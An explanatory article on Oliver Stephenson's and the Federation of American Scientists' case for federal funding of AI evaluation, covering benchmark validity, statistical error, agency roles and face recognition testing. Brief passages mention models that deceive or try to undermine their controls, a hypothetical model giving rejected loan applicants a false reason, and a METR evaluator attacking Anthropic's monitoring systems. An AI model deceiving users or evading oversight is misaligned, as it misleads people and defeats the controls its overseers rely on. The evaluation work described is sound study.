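# Oliver Stephenson on federal investment in AI evaluation and measurement science

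## What is AI measurement science, and what has Oliver Stephenson written about it?

AI measurement science is the study of how people test AI systems. Researchers ask whether a test measures what its makers claim, how precise the result is, and whether it still holds once the system is in real use. US federal agencies buy AI systems, write standards for them and look for security risks in them, and each of those jobs calls for tests officials can rely on. Oliver Stephenson, a geophysicist by training, worked on this subject at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-partisan nonprofit organisation for science and technology policy. In several texts from 2025 and 2026, FAS argued that the United States cannot yet characterise AI systems well enough, and that federal research money and institutions should close the gap.

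Stephenson studied physics at Cambridge and then took a doctorate in geophysics at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). The thesis, *Investigating the Earthquake Cycle on Multiple Temporal and Spatial Scales* (Stephenson, 2023), combined satellite radar with deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) to map earthquake damage quickly, in any weather and at night. According to Caltech, Stephenson's interest in AI goes back to a 2019 class that brought scientists together with AI experts, where Stephenson helped develop a method for mapping collapsed buildings. The American Geosciences Institute's *Oliver Stephenson Named 2022-2023 AGI Fisher Congressional Fellow* announced a year's placement on the staff of Congress. By then, NASA was adding a damage-mapping method from this research to its disaster response products. Stephenson advised on science and technology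 policy on Capitol Hill, then joined the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) as Associate Director for Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Policy. A January report on AI and cyber risk (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) still gave that title, but the FAS page *Oliver Stephenson* now lists Stephenson as the former holder of the post.

### What an evaluation measures

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it, or what harm it could cause. It is often a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. To run one, the evaluator puts each question to the model in a chosen wording, collects the answers, marks them against a key (or has a person or a second AI model mark them), and reports the share that were correct. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) say benchmarks are popular because they give standardised,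 reproducible numbers that people can compare across models, teams and years.

The difficulty is saying what the number means. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing commercial AI models, has published a list of open questions on the subject, *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*. Keller, Steed and Bergman wrote it with CAISI's Applied Systems Team. They begin by complaining that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone show that the measurement is valid.

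Ho and colleagues first discuss construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A developer might announce that a model is good at mathematical reasoning because it correctly answered many of the maths problems in a benchmark. The model may have reasoned its way to those answers, or it may have recalled similar problems from its training data, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Ho and colleagues give the example of the bar exam, which evaluators have used as a stand-in for legal reasoning. The exam works tolerably well for people because a person who passes it has usually picked up other skills too, such as how to read a document carefully or when to ask for help. Evaluators would have to establish separately that an AI system that passes the exam also has those skills.

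Choosing what to measure can be just as hard. Keller and colleagues ask how evaluators should define "AI-driven productivity" in different fields. For a programmer, it might mean hours saved, features shipped, or fewer faults six months later, and a tool could improve one of these while making another worse. They also want methods that separate average reliability from the best and worst cases. An assistant that is right 95 times in 100 may be good enough for drafting emails, but a hospital choosing one to suggest drug doses would care mostly about the five wrong answers.

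The next problem is generalisation, or whether a test result carries over to other settings. Keller and colleagues say that some evaluators generalise without justification, and ask how well tests before release predict a system's performance, risks and effects afterwards. The damage-mapping work at Caltech is a small example. Researchers can score such a method only on past earthquakes, but rescue teams need it to work on the next one, in a city with different buildings.

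Some of the open questions concern how benchmarks are made. Scores can shift with the wording of the prompt, and CAISI does not yet have a settled way of stating by how much. Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. Ho and colleagues note that the benchmark then gives an over-optimistic result, and the system may do poorly in real use. Publishing a benchmark lets other researchers check the questions for mistakes, but developers may also train on them, deliberately or by accident. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly, because a test can't distinguish between the leading models once they all get nearly everything right.

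Keller and colleagues also discuss new measurement tools. Evaluators can now examine a model's written reasoning and its hidden activations (the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer), and they increasingly use one AI model to grade another. Either approach might yield better measurements than grading the final answers by hand. But an AI grader makes mistakes that affect the score, so someone has to test the grader first.

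### How much a gap between two scores means

Keller and colleagues observe that some reports of benchmark results leave out error bars, the usual way of showing how uncertain a number is. Without them, it is harder to tell whether a difference between two models could be due to chance. For example, if Model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and Model B answers 85, B may not be the better model.

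The 100 questions are a sample of all the similar questions the evaluator could have asked, and a different hundred would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is 4.0 percentage points for Model A and 3.6 for Model B. The standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two figures, or about 5.4 points.

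So the 5-point gap is slightly smaller than its standard error. A 95% confidence interval, which extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from B being about 15 points better to about 5 points worse. The result is at best weak evidence that B is better.

Now suppose the evaluator asks 1,000 questions and the scores stay at 80% and 85%. The standard error of the difference falls to about 1.7 points, so the gap is nearly three times its standard error. The 95% interval runs from just under 2 points to just over 8, all in B's favour. About 460 questions would be enough to make the gap twice its standard error. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so an evaluator needs four times as many questions to halve it.

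This calculation treats the two scores as coming from separate samples. In practice both models usually answer the same questions, so the evaluator can compare them item by item, which often gives a more precise answer. That would not solve the problem with the small test here. If B got 15 questions right that A missed, and A got 10 right that B missed, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.0 points, hardly an improvement. Even if B got everything right that A did and five more, the comparison would depend on only those five questions. If two equally good models differed on only five questions, one of them would get all five right about one time in sixteen.

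The arithmetic also covers only the chance variation in which questions were selected. Many models give different answers to the same question on different runs, and changing the prompt or grader can also change a score. Keller and colleagues ask how evaluators should identify, quantify and report all these sources of uncertainty. Without that, a difference of a point or two is little evidence for ranking one model above another.

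### Why a precise score may still mislead

Asking more questions reduces sampling error but doesn't improve construct validity or generalisation. An evaluator could ask Model B 100,000 exam questions, measure its score at 85% to within a fraction of a point, and still not know whether a law firm should use it to review contracts. The exam questions are short and self-contained, each with one right answer, whereas the firm's files are long and sometimes contradictory, and colleagues change their minds about what they want.

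The same benchmark score can also belong to a useless tool or a very good one, depending on how the job is set up. Suppose a job has ten steps, each about as hard as one benchmark question, and any mistake spoils the result. If mistakes at different steps are independent, a model that is right 85% of the time would finish the job correctly about 20% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time about 11%. Both figures could be far higher if the system or a person can catch errors along the way.

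A score also needs something to stand beside. Keller and colleagues point out that many evaluations have no baseline, meaning a measure of how well people do the task without AI, or how well they do it with AI's help. An accuracy figure for a diagnostic tool says little until it sits next to the accuracy of expert physicians. A baseline can change the reading of a result entirely. Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 exercise by Christopher Mouton and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, in which teams planned biological attacks with or without the help of a language model. The plans made with a model's help were no more viable than those made with the internet alone. Had the researchers looked only at what the models produced, they might have reported an alarming amount of relevant information, much of which was already online. (The finding holds for the models of 2023, which were much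 weaker than today's.)

The most direct remedy is to measure systems where people use them. Keller and colleagues call for reproducible experiments on what changes after deployment, including whether AI helps people do physical tasks such as laboratory work, and for ways to estimate how much difference a safeguard makes. They also want evaluators to consult the users and specialists who know the work, which rarely happens now. Ho and colleagues similarly recommend pilots, randomised trials and continued monitoring alongside benchmarks.

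Such studies take longer than a benchmark run, and they need the vendor's permission. Ho and colleagues describe a leading law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of a new AI platform. The two sides removed the clause after last-minute negotiations. The school has many specialists in contracts and AI governance, and buyers with less expertise presumably miss such clauses more often.

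### The federal bodies involved

The FAS proposals repeatedly mention four parts of the US government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, describes itself as the country's lead agency for measurement science and standards (NIST 2026). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it the job of leading the science of measuring and evaluating AI models.

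CAISI is part of NIST. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Department of Commerce announced the new name and a mission more focused on innovation, as ExecutiveGov reported in *Commerce Dept to Reorganize AI Safety Institute to Advance AI Development*. CAISI evaluates commercial AI models, particularly for risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and works on evaluation methods with the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and the intelligence agencies.

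The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for research, mostly through grants to universities. It also helps researchers get computing power for AI work. In *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, Kelley (2026) reported in September on a new NSF centre for that purpose.

The Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories, with some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and long experience of classified work, including on nuclear weapons. Outside organisations run most of them for the department. Ho and colleagues record that the department worked with CAISI, before it took its present name, on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

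### The relevant FAS texts

Stephenson's FAS profile lists four texts relevant to federal AI evaluation. It names no co-authors, but the wording of at least two texts suggests joint work, so it is safest to treat all four as FAS publications to which Stephenson contributed.

- **24 March 2025:** *Securing American AI Leadership*, a public comment in which FAS, writing as "we", recommends policies on AI innovation, adoption and trust.
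- **28 July 2025:** *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, an FAS blog post on Stephenson's publication list that assesses the plan and warns that low public trust could hold back AI adoption.
- **5 February 2026:** Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a policy memo, also in the first person plural, that proposes a new research centre for the Department of Commerce.
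- **6 May 2026:** Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a report by more than one author (the acknowledgements refer to "the authors") on errors and bias in face recognition.

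## Why should the federal government pay for it?

The Federation of American Scientists gives most of its reasons in its memo on a National AI Laboratory (NAIL). With the other FAS texts added, the argument has four premises:

1. Companies and universities, left to themselves, do too little research on how to evaluate AI.
2. People and businesses will not adopt AI systems they do not trust, and better evaluation would give them grounds for trust.
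3. The United States cannot lead on international AI standards without evaluation methods that other countries trust.
4. The government needs technical experts who serve the public interest, so that it can find security risks in AI systems and decide which technology to put under export controls.

Adoption and standards are reasons to want the research, but they don't show that taxpayers have to fund it, since companies pay for much valuable research themselves. The case for federal money depends heavily on whether companies and universities do too little of this research.

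### Evaluation methods as a public good

Economists generally expect markets to supply too little of a public good, which is something that one person's use does not deplete and that nobody can easily stop others from using. People can benefit from it without paying, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

Suppose a reliable way to test whether AI medical assistants give dangerous advice would cost $2 million to develop and would save each of 50 hospital groups $100,000. The total benefit would be $5 million, so the work is worth doing, but no hospital group will spend $2 million to save $100,000. They could split the cost at $40,000 each, but any one of them would do better to pay nothing and use the method for free once the others had published it. A company that sells one of these assistants might pay for everything, but it would prefer a test its own product passes.

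A published method fits the definition well, because one laboratory's use of it doesn't make it less useful to others. A test set fits less well, because it loses its value once developers train on it. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but it also lets the owner charge for access, so a private firm could run the test as a business. The argument for public money is therefore much stronger for developing methods than for testing one company's product.

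Stephenson does not appear to argue for federal funding in terms of public goods in the economist's sense. In the NAIL memo, FAS refers to "the public interest" but never to a public good in that sense. The phrase "public good" does occur in an FAS write-up of a panel on AI and energy in which Stephenson took part, but there it means the general welfare. The economic argument is a reconstruction from the FAS texts, and others have made it more directly.

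Watney (2023), co-founder of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy organisation, blamed "market failures" in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, testimony to a House committee. Watney said companies spend less time understanding how their models reach decisions than finding commercial uses for them. They also publicise the benchmarks that make their own models look best, which makes models hard to compare. A common benchmark would help every buyer, but a company that does badly on it has no reason to promote it.

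### Two fuller accounts of the market failure

The Federation of American Scientists published *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo that an unnamed fellow in one of its policy programmes wrote before the AI Action Plan came out. The fellow accepts that companies will fix failures that cost them money, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service or a self-driving car that crashes. But they are less likely to pay for research into the unexpected abilities that models develop as they grow, because it is expensive and brings little immediate return. Protecting AI infrastructure from foreign states may take years of work that companies fail to coordinate. If something goes wrong when many AI agents interact, it may be unclear who is liable, so nobody has much reason to prevent it.

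Basic research on how models behave is close to a textbook public good. Unclear liability is a different problem, and Congress might do more about it by changing the law than by funding research.

Stephenson proposes an AI Frontier Science Fellowship at the NSF, at about $40 million a year. It would support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and pay other researchers to spend fixed terms awarding small, fast grants. A pilot could start at $5–10 million under the NSF's existing powers. Stephenson also wants a research consortium led by the NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The government would pay for staff, companies would contribute models and computing credits, and universities would supply researchers. The memo gives no price for the consortium.

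*Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, a January 2025 memo by Robusto for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress for an extra $47.7 million for AI work at NIST, the full amount the agency had requested for that year. The money would fund shared infrastructure such as testing methods, model evaluations and standards, including work that "no individual firm is incentivized or in the position to develop alone". Robusto compares this to the early internet, when DARPA paid for the protocols and private companies built on them. Shared standards also make it easier for new companies to enter the market, which established companies have little reason to pay for.

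Robusto's version is closer to the strict public-good argument, but a sceptic could ask why the beneficiaries don't pay for the standards themselves, since so many of them are already organised. Robusto reports that more than 90 groups, including OpenAI, backed the request, and that NIST had formed a consortium of nearly 300 AI organisations. One answer to the sceptic is that a body financed by the largest developers might write tests that suit them. Watney suggests that federal agencies invest alongside companies and philanthropists.

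Neither memo estimates how much evaluation research companies already fund, so neither figure measures a shortfall. They are prices for particular programmes.

Universities are not much of an alternative to federal funding, because federal grants already pay for much of their research. They also depend on companies for access to the leading models. In its March 2025 public comment, FAS noted that more than 350 researchers had signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", or legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. A safe harbor would cost almost nothing. Some evaluations don't get done because researchers fear being sued, and bigger grants would not solve that problem.

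### Does adoption depend on trust?

In the same public comment, FAS told the White House that "without public trust, AI adoption will stall". The fellow cites a poll in which only 32% of Americans said they trusted AI, and expects low trust to slow adoption. But a poll of attitudes can't show by itself that distrust changes what people do.

Face recognition is a useful check because people have argued about it for years. A May 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that 131 million Americans use it every day, for example to unlock a phone or open a banking app. Presumably few of them have looked at an official accuracy test. They can see for themselves whether the phone unlocks. Distrust has mattered more where people have no choice about being scanned. San Francisco and Boston banned police use of the technology, and Portland banned private companies from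 using it in public places.

Better evaluation can also reduce trust. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition system and reported that it wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80% rather than the 99% the company recommended for police work. The ACLU answered that a system with an unsafe default setting was itself a danger. An agreed test protocol would have settled part of this dispute in advance, but it might not have made anyone more willing to buy the product.

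The premise is more convincing for businesses. FAS gives the example of a company that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model and needs to know that it won't recommend something harmful. Dangerous answers may be too rare to show up in ordinary use, so a good test would help. But the company could be liable for those answers, which gives it a reason to pay for testing itself. The example therefore supports public funding for a shared testing method more than for each company's own checks.

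### Standards, security and export controls

FAS writes that allies want American leadership on standards while adversaries promote their own approaches. It doesn't describe a case in which the United States lost an argument over AI standards because it lacked a good test, so the link between good tests and influence over standards is plausible but not demonstrated. NIST's face recognition tests offer some support, because they show that a trusted American test can attract foreign companies, including Toshiba of Japan, Idemia of France and SenseTime of China. Good methods don't guarantee influence, though, because other countries can use a published American method and still disagree about what score is good enough.

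The government's need for its own experts is the most secure of the four premises. The government is the customer here, and national defence is the classic public good. FAS points out that checking whether a model could leak particular secret data may require a security clearance. Officials also have to decide whether a chip or model is powerful enough to warrant export controls, and the company that would lose the sales is a poor judge of that. FAS acknowledges that industry laboratories work on some of the same questions, but it wants the government to have advice from people without a commercial stake in the answer.

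This justifies a group of capable experts. It is a weaker argument for a broad research programme, though FAS argues that top researchers are more likely to come if they can also do fundamental work.

### What private evaluators already do

A sceptic could reply that private money already funds this work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's use of outside testers, and in the autumn of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic gave evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot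 veto what they publish, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

The arrangement has produced substantive criticism. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Earlier, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

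METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk and say where Anthropic had removed something important. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. This is an understandable commercial reason, but it illustrates the public-good problem, because a company has the most reason to withhold the knowledge that would be most useful to others.

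OpenAI followed in November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. These terms are looser than those of June 2026, when METR (2026) tested the model GPT-5.6 Sol and needed OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve its post. The new projects are short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. They are allowed to explain the limits of their access publicly, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the deal.

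OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four assessor groups seem free to talk to employees, and at least one of those must involve OpenAI before having a serious conversation with anyone the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, but welcomed OpenAI's decision to admit credible evaluators when nobody had forced it to.

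These projects weaken the claim that private funders won't pay for evaluation, but they leave a good deal undone. OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and writing such standards is part of NIST's normal work. METR's six people at Anthropic also don't help a hospital choose a diagnostic tool or tell the Commerce Department what a Chinese model can do.

Federal money alone would not solve the access problem, because a publicly funded evaluator would still need the company's agreement or a legal right to see the same evidence, and might have to keep it just as secret. Public funds are better suited to work that others can inspect and repeat, such as methods, reference data and studies of systems already in use.

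### Face recognition, where federal testing already exists

NIST has tested commercial face recognition for many years. Watney cited its public leaderboard as a model for AI generally, because companies compete to do well on it. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes what the tests achieved and why people still went to jail because of bad matches.

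The tests count false positives, which match two different people, and false negatives, which miss a true match. A stricter threshold for declaring a match reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so NIST holds one rate fixed and measures the other. In January 2025, the best system missed 0.13% of true matches between good frontal photographs, with the threshold set to allow about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. That was a third of the best error rate in 2020.

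Police more often search for one face among many. NIST ran mugshots against a gallery of 1.6 million others, and the best system missed about one true match in 2,000. When the person wasn't in the gallery, it returned a false match in about one search in 300, so if police ran 1,000 such searches, they would get about three matches, all to innocent people. The mugshots were clear photographs. When NIST used the same system to search for kiosk pictures among visa photographs, it missed about one match in 30.

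NIST also measured how errors vary between groups, using more than a billion pairs of photographs of different people. Across the ten best systems, false positives were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. For the top system of March 2025, the false positive rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Estimates for such small groups are noisy, and the ratio of two noisy estimates is even noisier. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told FAS that the gap between racial groups is only about 1.5-fold in practice.

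NIST keeps the programme's photographs private, so companies can't easily tune their systems to them. The same chief scientist said the results had helped the company find and reduce differences between racial groups. FAS examined eight companies that had submitted several versions of their systems. It found that Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had narrowed the gaps by region of birth, sex and age, while SenseTime's gaps had widened.

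Yet by March 2026, at least nine wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, had been documented in the United States after false facial recognition matches. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he didn't commit. Police had searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, then steered the victim towards identifying Gatlin. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. Nine is a minimum because nobody keeps a full count, and it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

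Part of the explanation is that NIST tested an easier task than the one the police were performing. Its demographic tests use pictures of about passport-check quality, because nobody has a large collection of bad surveillance images with known identities. NIST also doesn't test the galleries that commercial systems search. The ACLU of Florida says the same is true of local police databases, and that vendors cite their test results to government buyers as evidence of reliability. A company can then use an accurate score on one task to sell its system for another.

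Human error explains the rest. FAS reports that people miss many of the mistakes facial recognition software makes, partly because both struggle with the same faces, and that some investigators treated a match as proof. In one case the surveillance image was too poor to search, so a detective who thought the suspect looked like Woody Harrelson searched with a photograph of the actor.

FAS asks for more federal research on poor-quality images, and for tools that warn users when a photograph is too bad to rely on. It puts at least as much weight on rules for using the technology, such as Detroit's requirement that police find other evidence before putting a matched suspect in a line-up. Even good rules can fail. New York's police department treats a match only as a lead, but its officers arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had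 described.

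## Which agencies should do the work, and what has happened since?

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) replied in March with 22 recommendations, about ten of which concern evaluation or measurement. The White House has since adopted several of these ideas on paper. Meanwhile, the office that FAS most wanted the White House to support has lost its leader and reportedly had to stop publishing its reviews of AI models.

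### A national initiative on explainability

The most ambitious research proposal is a Public-Private National Initiative for AI Explainability. An AI system is explainable to the extent that people can find out why it produced a particular output. Developers can look up any of the billions of numbers inside a large neural network, but this explains very little because nobody chose those numbers individually and there are so many of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal computations produce which behaviour. FAS thought this work was promising but immature, and wanted the government to organise a project like the Human Genome Project to map the inner workings of advanced models.

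The president would start the project with an executive order that gave each agency a part:

- OSTP would coordinate the agencies.
- DARPA would lead the research, building on an earlier programme of its own.
- NIST would develop standards and benchmarks for explainability.
- The NSF would fund university research through its National AI Research Institutes.
- The Department of Energy would contribute computing power and its experience of running large scientific projects.

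The White House would then bring in companies and universities, which would share costs, data and computing power and give researchers access to advanced models. Finally, the administration would ask Congress for several years of funding.

The participants would build open models, datasets and tools, study which explanations help users, and keep a catalogue of techniques with their strengths and weaknesses. They would also agree on metrics and set "common tasks", well-defined problems that many teams can attempt, with open data and a standard score.

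Researchers could secretly train a loan-screening model to reject people from certain postcodes, then challenge other teams to find the rule. Because the researchers know the rule, they could score each team's explanation. Without a known answer, it is hard to tell a true explanation from a false but plausible one. The model might tell rejected applicants that their income was too low when the real reason was their postcode. If the applicants believed this, the false explanation would score highly in a user satisfaction survey. However, a technique that finds planted rules may not work on behaviour that nobody planted.

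DARPA's earlier programme, Explainable AI, ran from 2017 to 2021. DARPA started it because autonomous systems would be less effective if they couldn't explain their decisions to their users, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022). At the time, the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, tended to be the hardest to explain, while decision trees were easy to follow but less accurate. DARPA pursued three solutions: altering deep learning so that networks learned features people recognise, building better models out of structures that were easy to follow from the start, and fitting a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one. FAS credits the programme with advances, but argues that AI has grown so much since that the government needs a more ambitious effort.

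FAS gives no budget for the initiative, saying only that a "modest investment" could attract a lot of private money. The possible budgets vary widely. In fiscal 2024 the House proposed $20 million for NSF research on explainability, according to FAS's *Tracking AI Provisions in FY 2024 Appropriations Bills*, whereas the Human Genome Project cost roughly $3 billion. A budget of $20 million would pay for a set of university grants, but mapping the most advanced models would require something closer to $3 billion.

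### The "Stephenson et al." citation

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo by one of its policy fellows, also raises the idea of shared metrics. It suggests that NIST could develop benchmarks for interpretability, and cites "Stephenson et al., 2025". This is most likely the March 2025 comment, which proposes such benchmarks and appears on Stephenson's list of publications. If so, "et al." is further evidence that Stephenson had co-authors, since the fellow thanks Stephenson for feedback on the memo and so presumably knew who had worked on the comment.

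The fellow also proposes that agencies buying AI for high-stakes uses prefer systems whose workings people can understand, perhaps by treating a lack of understanding as one of the costs of the purchase. Agencies would need a way to rank systems by interpretability, and the fellow concedes that defining one is difficult at present, so the measurement research would have to come first.

Stephenson reports that AI companies expected to need five to ten years to reliably understand how their models work internally, while some experts expected human-level general AI as early as 2027. If both forecasts are right, officials will have to decide whether to use very powerful systems that nobody understands. Most of the available evidence would come from testing how the systems behave, and Stephenson accepts that a safety strategy needs such tests as well as interpretability.

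### NIST

FAS asked the administration to make NIST's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, central to its AI policy. No law established the institute, so a new administration could easily close or redirect it. FAS noted that a bill to establish it in law had advanced in Congress with bipartisan support.

FAS also wanted a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that would raise private money for the agency's work and help it find specialists and work with companies. Congress created a similar body for the Department of Energy in 2022, the Foundation for Energy Security and Innovation. Members of both parties had already introduced a bill for a NIST version. FAS suggested that the administration first order a study, because a similar report had helped lead to the energy foundation. The NIST foundation would need strict rules to keep donors from influencing the agency's tests.

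Under another proposal, developers would confidentially report dangerous new abilities found in testing to a federal clearinghouse, and the White House would direct agencies to form working groups to respond. A separate proposal calls for a voluntary hub, possibly at NIST, to collect reports of AI incidents from real use. These reports would show evaluators the gaps in their tests, since they can only test for problems they have thought of.

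The last NIST proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) was for NIST and the Department of Energy to agree on a standard way to measure and forecast AI's energy use, with voluntary reports from developers. A later FAS memo on AI's environmental footprint explains what is wrong with the present measures. Data centres usually report power usage effectiveness, which is the total power a building draws divided by the power that reaches its computers. If two data centres each draw 11 megawatts and deliver 10 to the computers, both score 1.1, which is very good. One of them might have newer chips and do twice as much computing with the same power, but the measure would not show it.

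Accounting rules can matter even more. The memo cites an analysis of Meta's data centres in 2022. Meta reported 273 tonnes of carbon dioxide after counting the clean-power credits it had bought, while the analysis put the figure at more than 3.8 million tonnes, based on the mix of power on the local grids. Both numbers may be correct, but only the second is much use to a grid planner trying to understand what the data centres did.

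### The NSF and the Department of Energy

Besides its part in the explainability initiative, the NSF would expand the National AI Research Resource from a pilot into a permanent programme. The resource gives academics computing power, datasets and AI tools that they could not otherwise afford. FAS presents it mainly as a way to stop a few companies from dominating AI research, but it would also help with evaluation, because running a large model on enough questions to get a precise score costs money.

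The Department of Energy would work on tests that are too dangerous to publish. FAS proposed that it run a "Bio Capability Evaluations" programme with the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies. The programme would test whether AI tools for biology could help someone do harm, for example by identifying mutations that let a virus evade a vaccine. The Department of Energy would set up a "sandbox", a controlled setting for continuous testing, and the results would inform intelligence assessments. FAS calls for steady funding but doesn't say how much.

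FAS also wanted an AI and Computing Laboratory at the department, with several years of funding and the freedom to hire and buy quickly. Less than a year later, FAS proposed a national AI laboratory for the Department of Commerce.

This division of labour mostly follows what each agency already does well, but some responsibilities could overlap. For example, the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy could both test the same language model for biological risks, and FAS doesn't say whose result would count if they disagreed. Two independent tests of something so important may be useful, provided someone has the job of comparing them.

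### What the AI Action Plan took up

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July, included much of this agenda. It called for a DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness, involving CAISI and the NSF. The Department of Energy and the NSF would support NIST's work on measurement science and invest in testbeds for trying out AI systems in secure but realistic conditions. NIST would publish guidance to help agencies run their own evaluations, and CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods.

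The plan also assigned CAISI to test advanced American models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. CAISI was to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate".

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) can't confidently take much credit for this, because the White House received more than 10,000 comments and other groups had asked for similar things. In *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, FAS claimed only that some of the plan's proposals echoed its own. The plan did not include the NIST Foundation or the energy standard.

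The article welcomed the role for CAISI and the research on interpretability and evaluation. But it warned that the plan "will remain aspirational without funding, proper staffing, and clear timelines", and that deep cuts across the government conflicted with the plan's goals. Congress would have to ensure the plan had proper support.

Two of FAS's objections were about measurement. The plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. FAS replied that bias in AI is proven and measurable, and that NIST itself had measured it in face recognition. The plan also called for agencies to buy only from developers who made sure their models were free from "top-down ideological bias". FAS pointed out that this has no standard definition. Without one, neither officials nor developers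 can establish whether a product complies.

### Politics and money

By the time the Action Plan appeared, the Department of Commerce had dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, criticised NIST for becoming a safety evaluation agency but supported its work on measurement science. Safety evaluation and measurement science are hard to separate in practice. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon measures safety, and it raises the same questions about validity and error as any other test. The Action Plan included this kind of testing in CAISI's work.

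The warning about money was reasonable. The administration's budget request for fiscal 2026 would have cut the NSF by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut, but a threat of that size makes it hard for researchers to plan work that takes years.

In June 2026, the House science committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

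### The halt to CAISI's public reports

In the spring of 2026, CAISI seemed to be gaining influence. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (CDO Magazine, 2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the order's main provision as a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release.

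A week later, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

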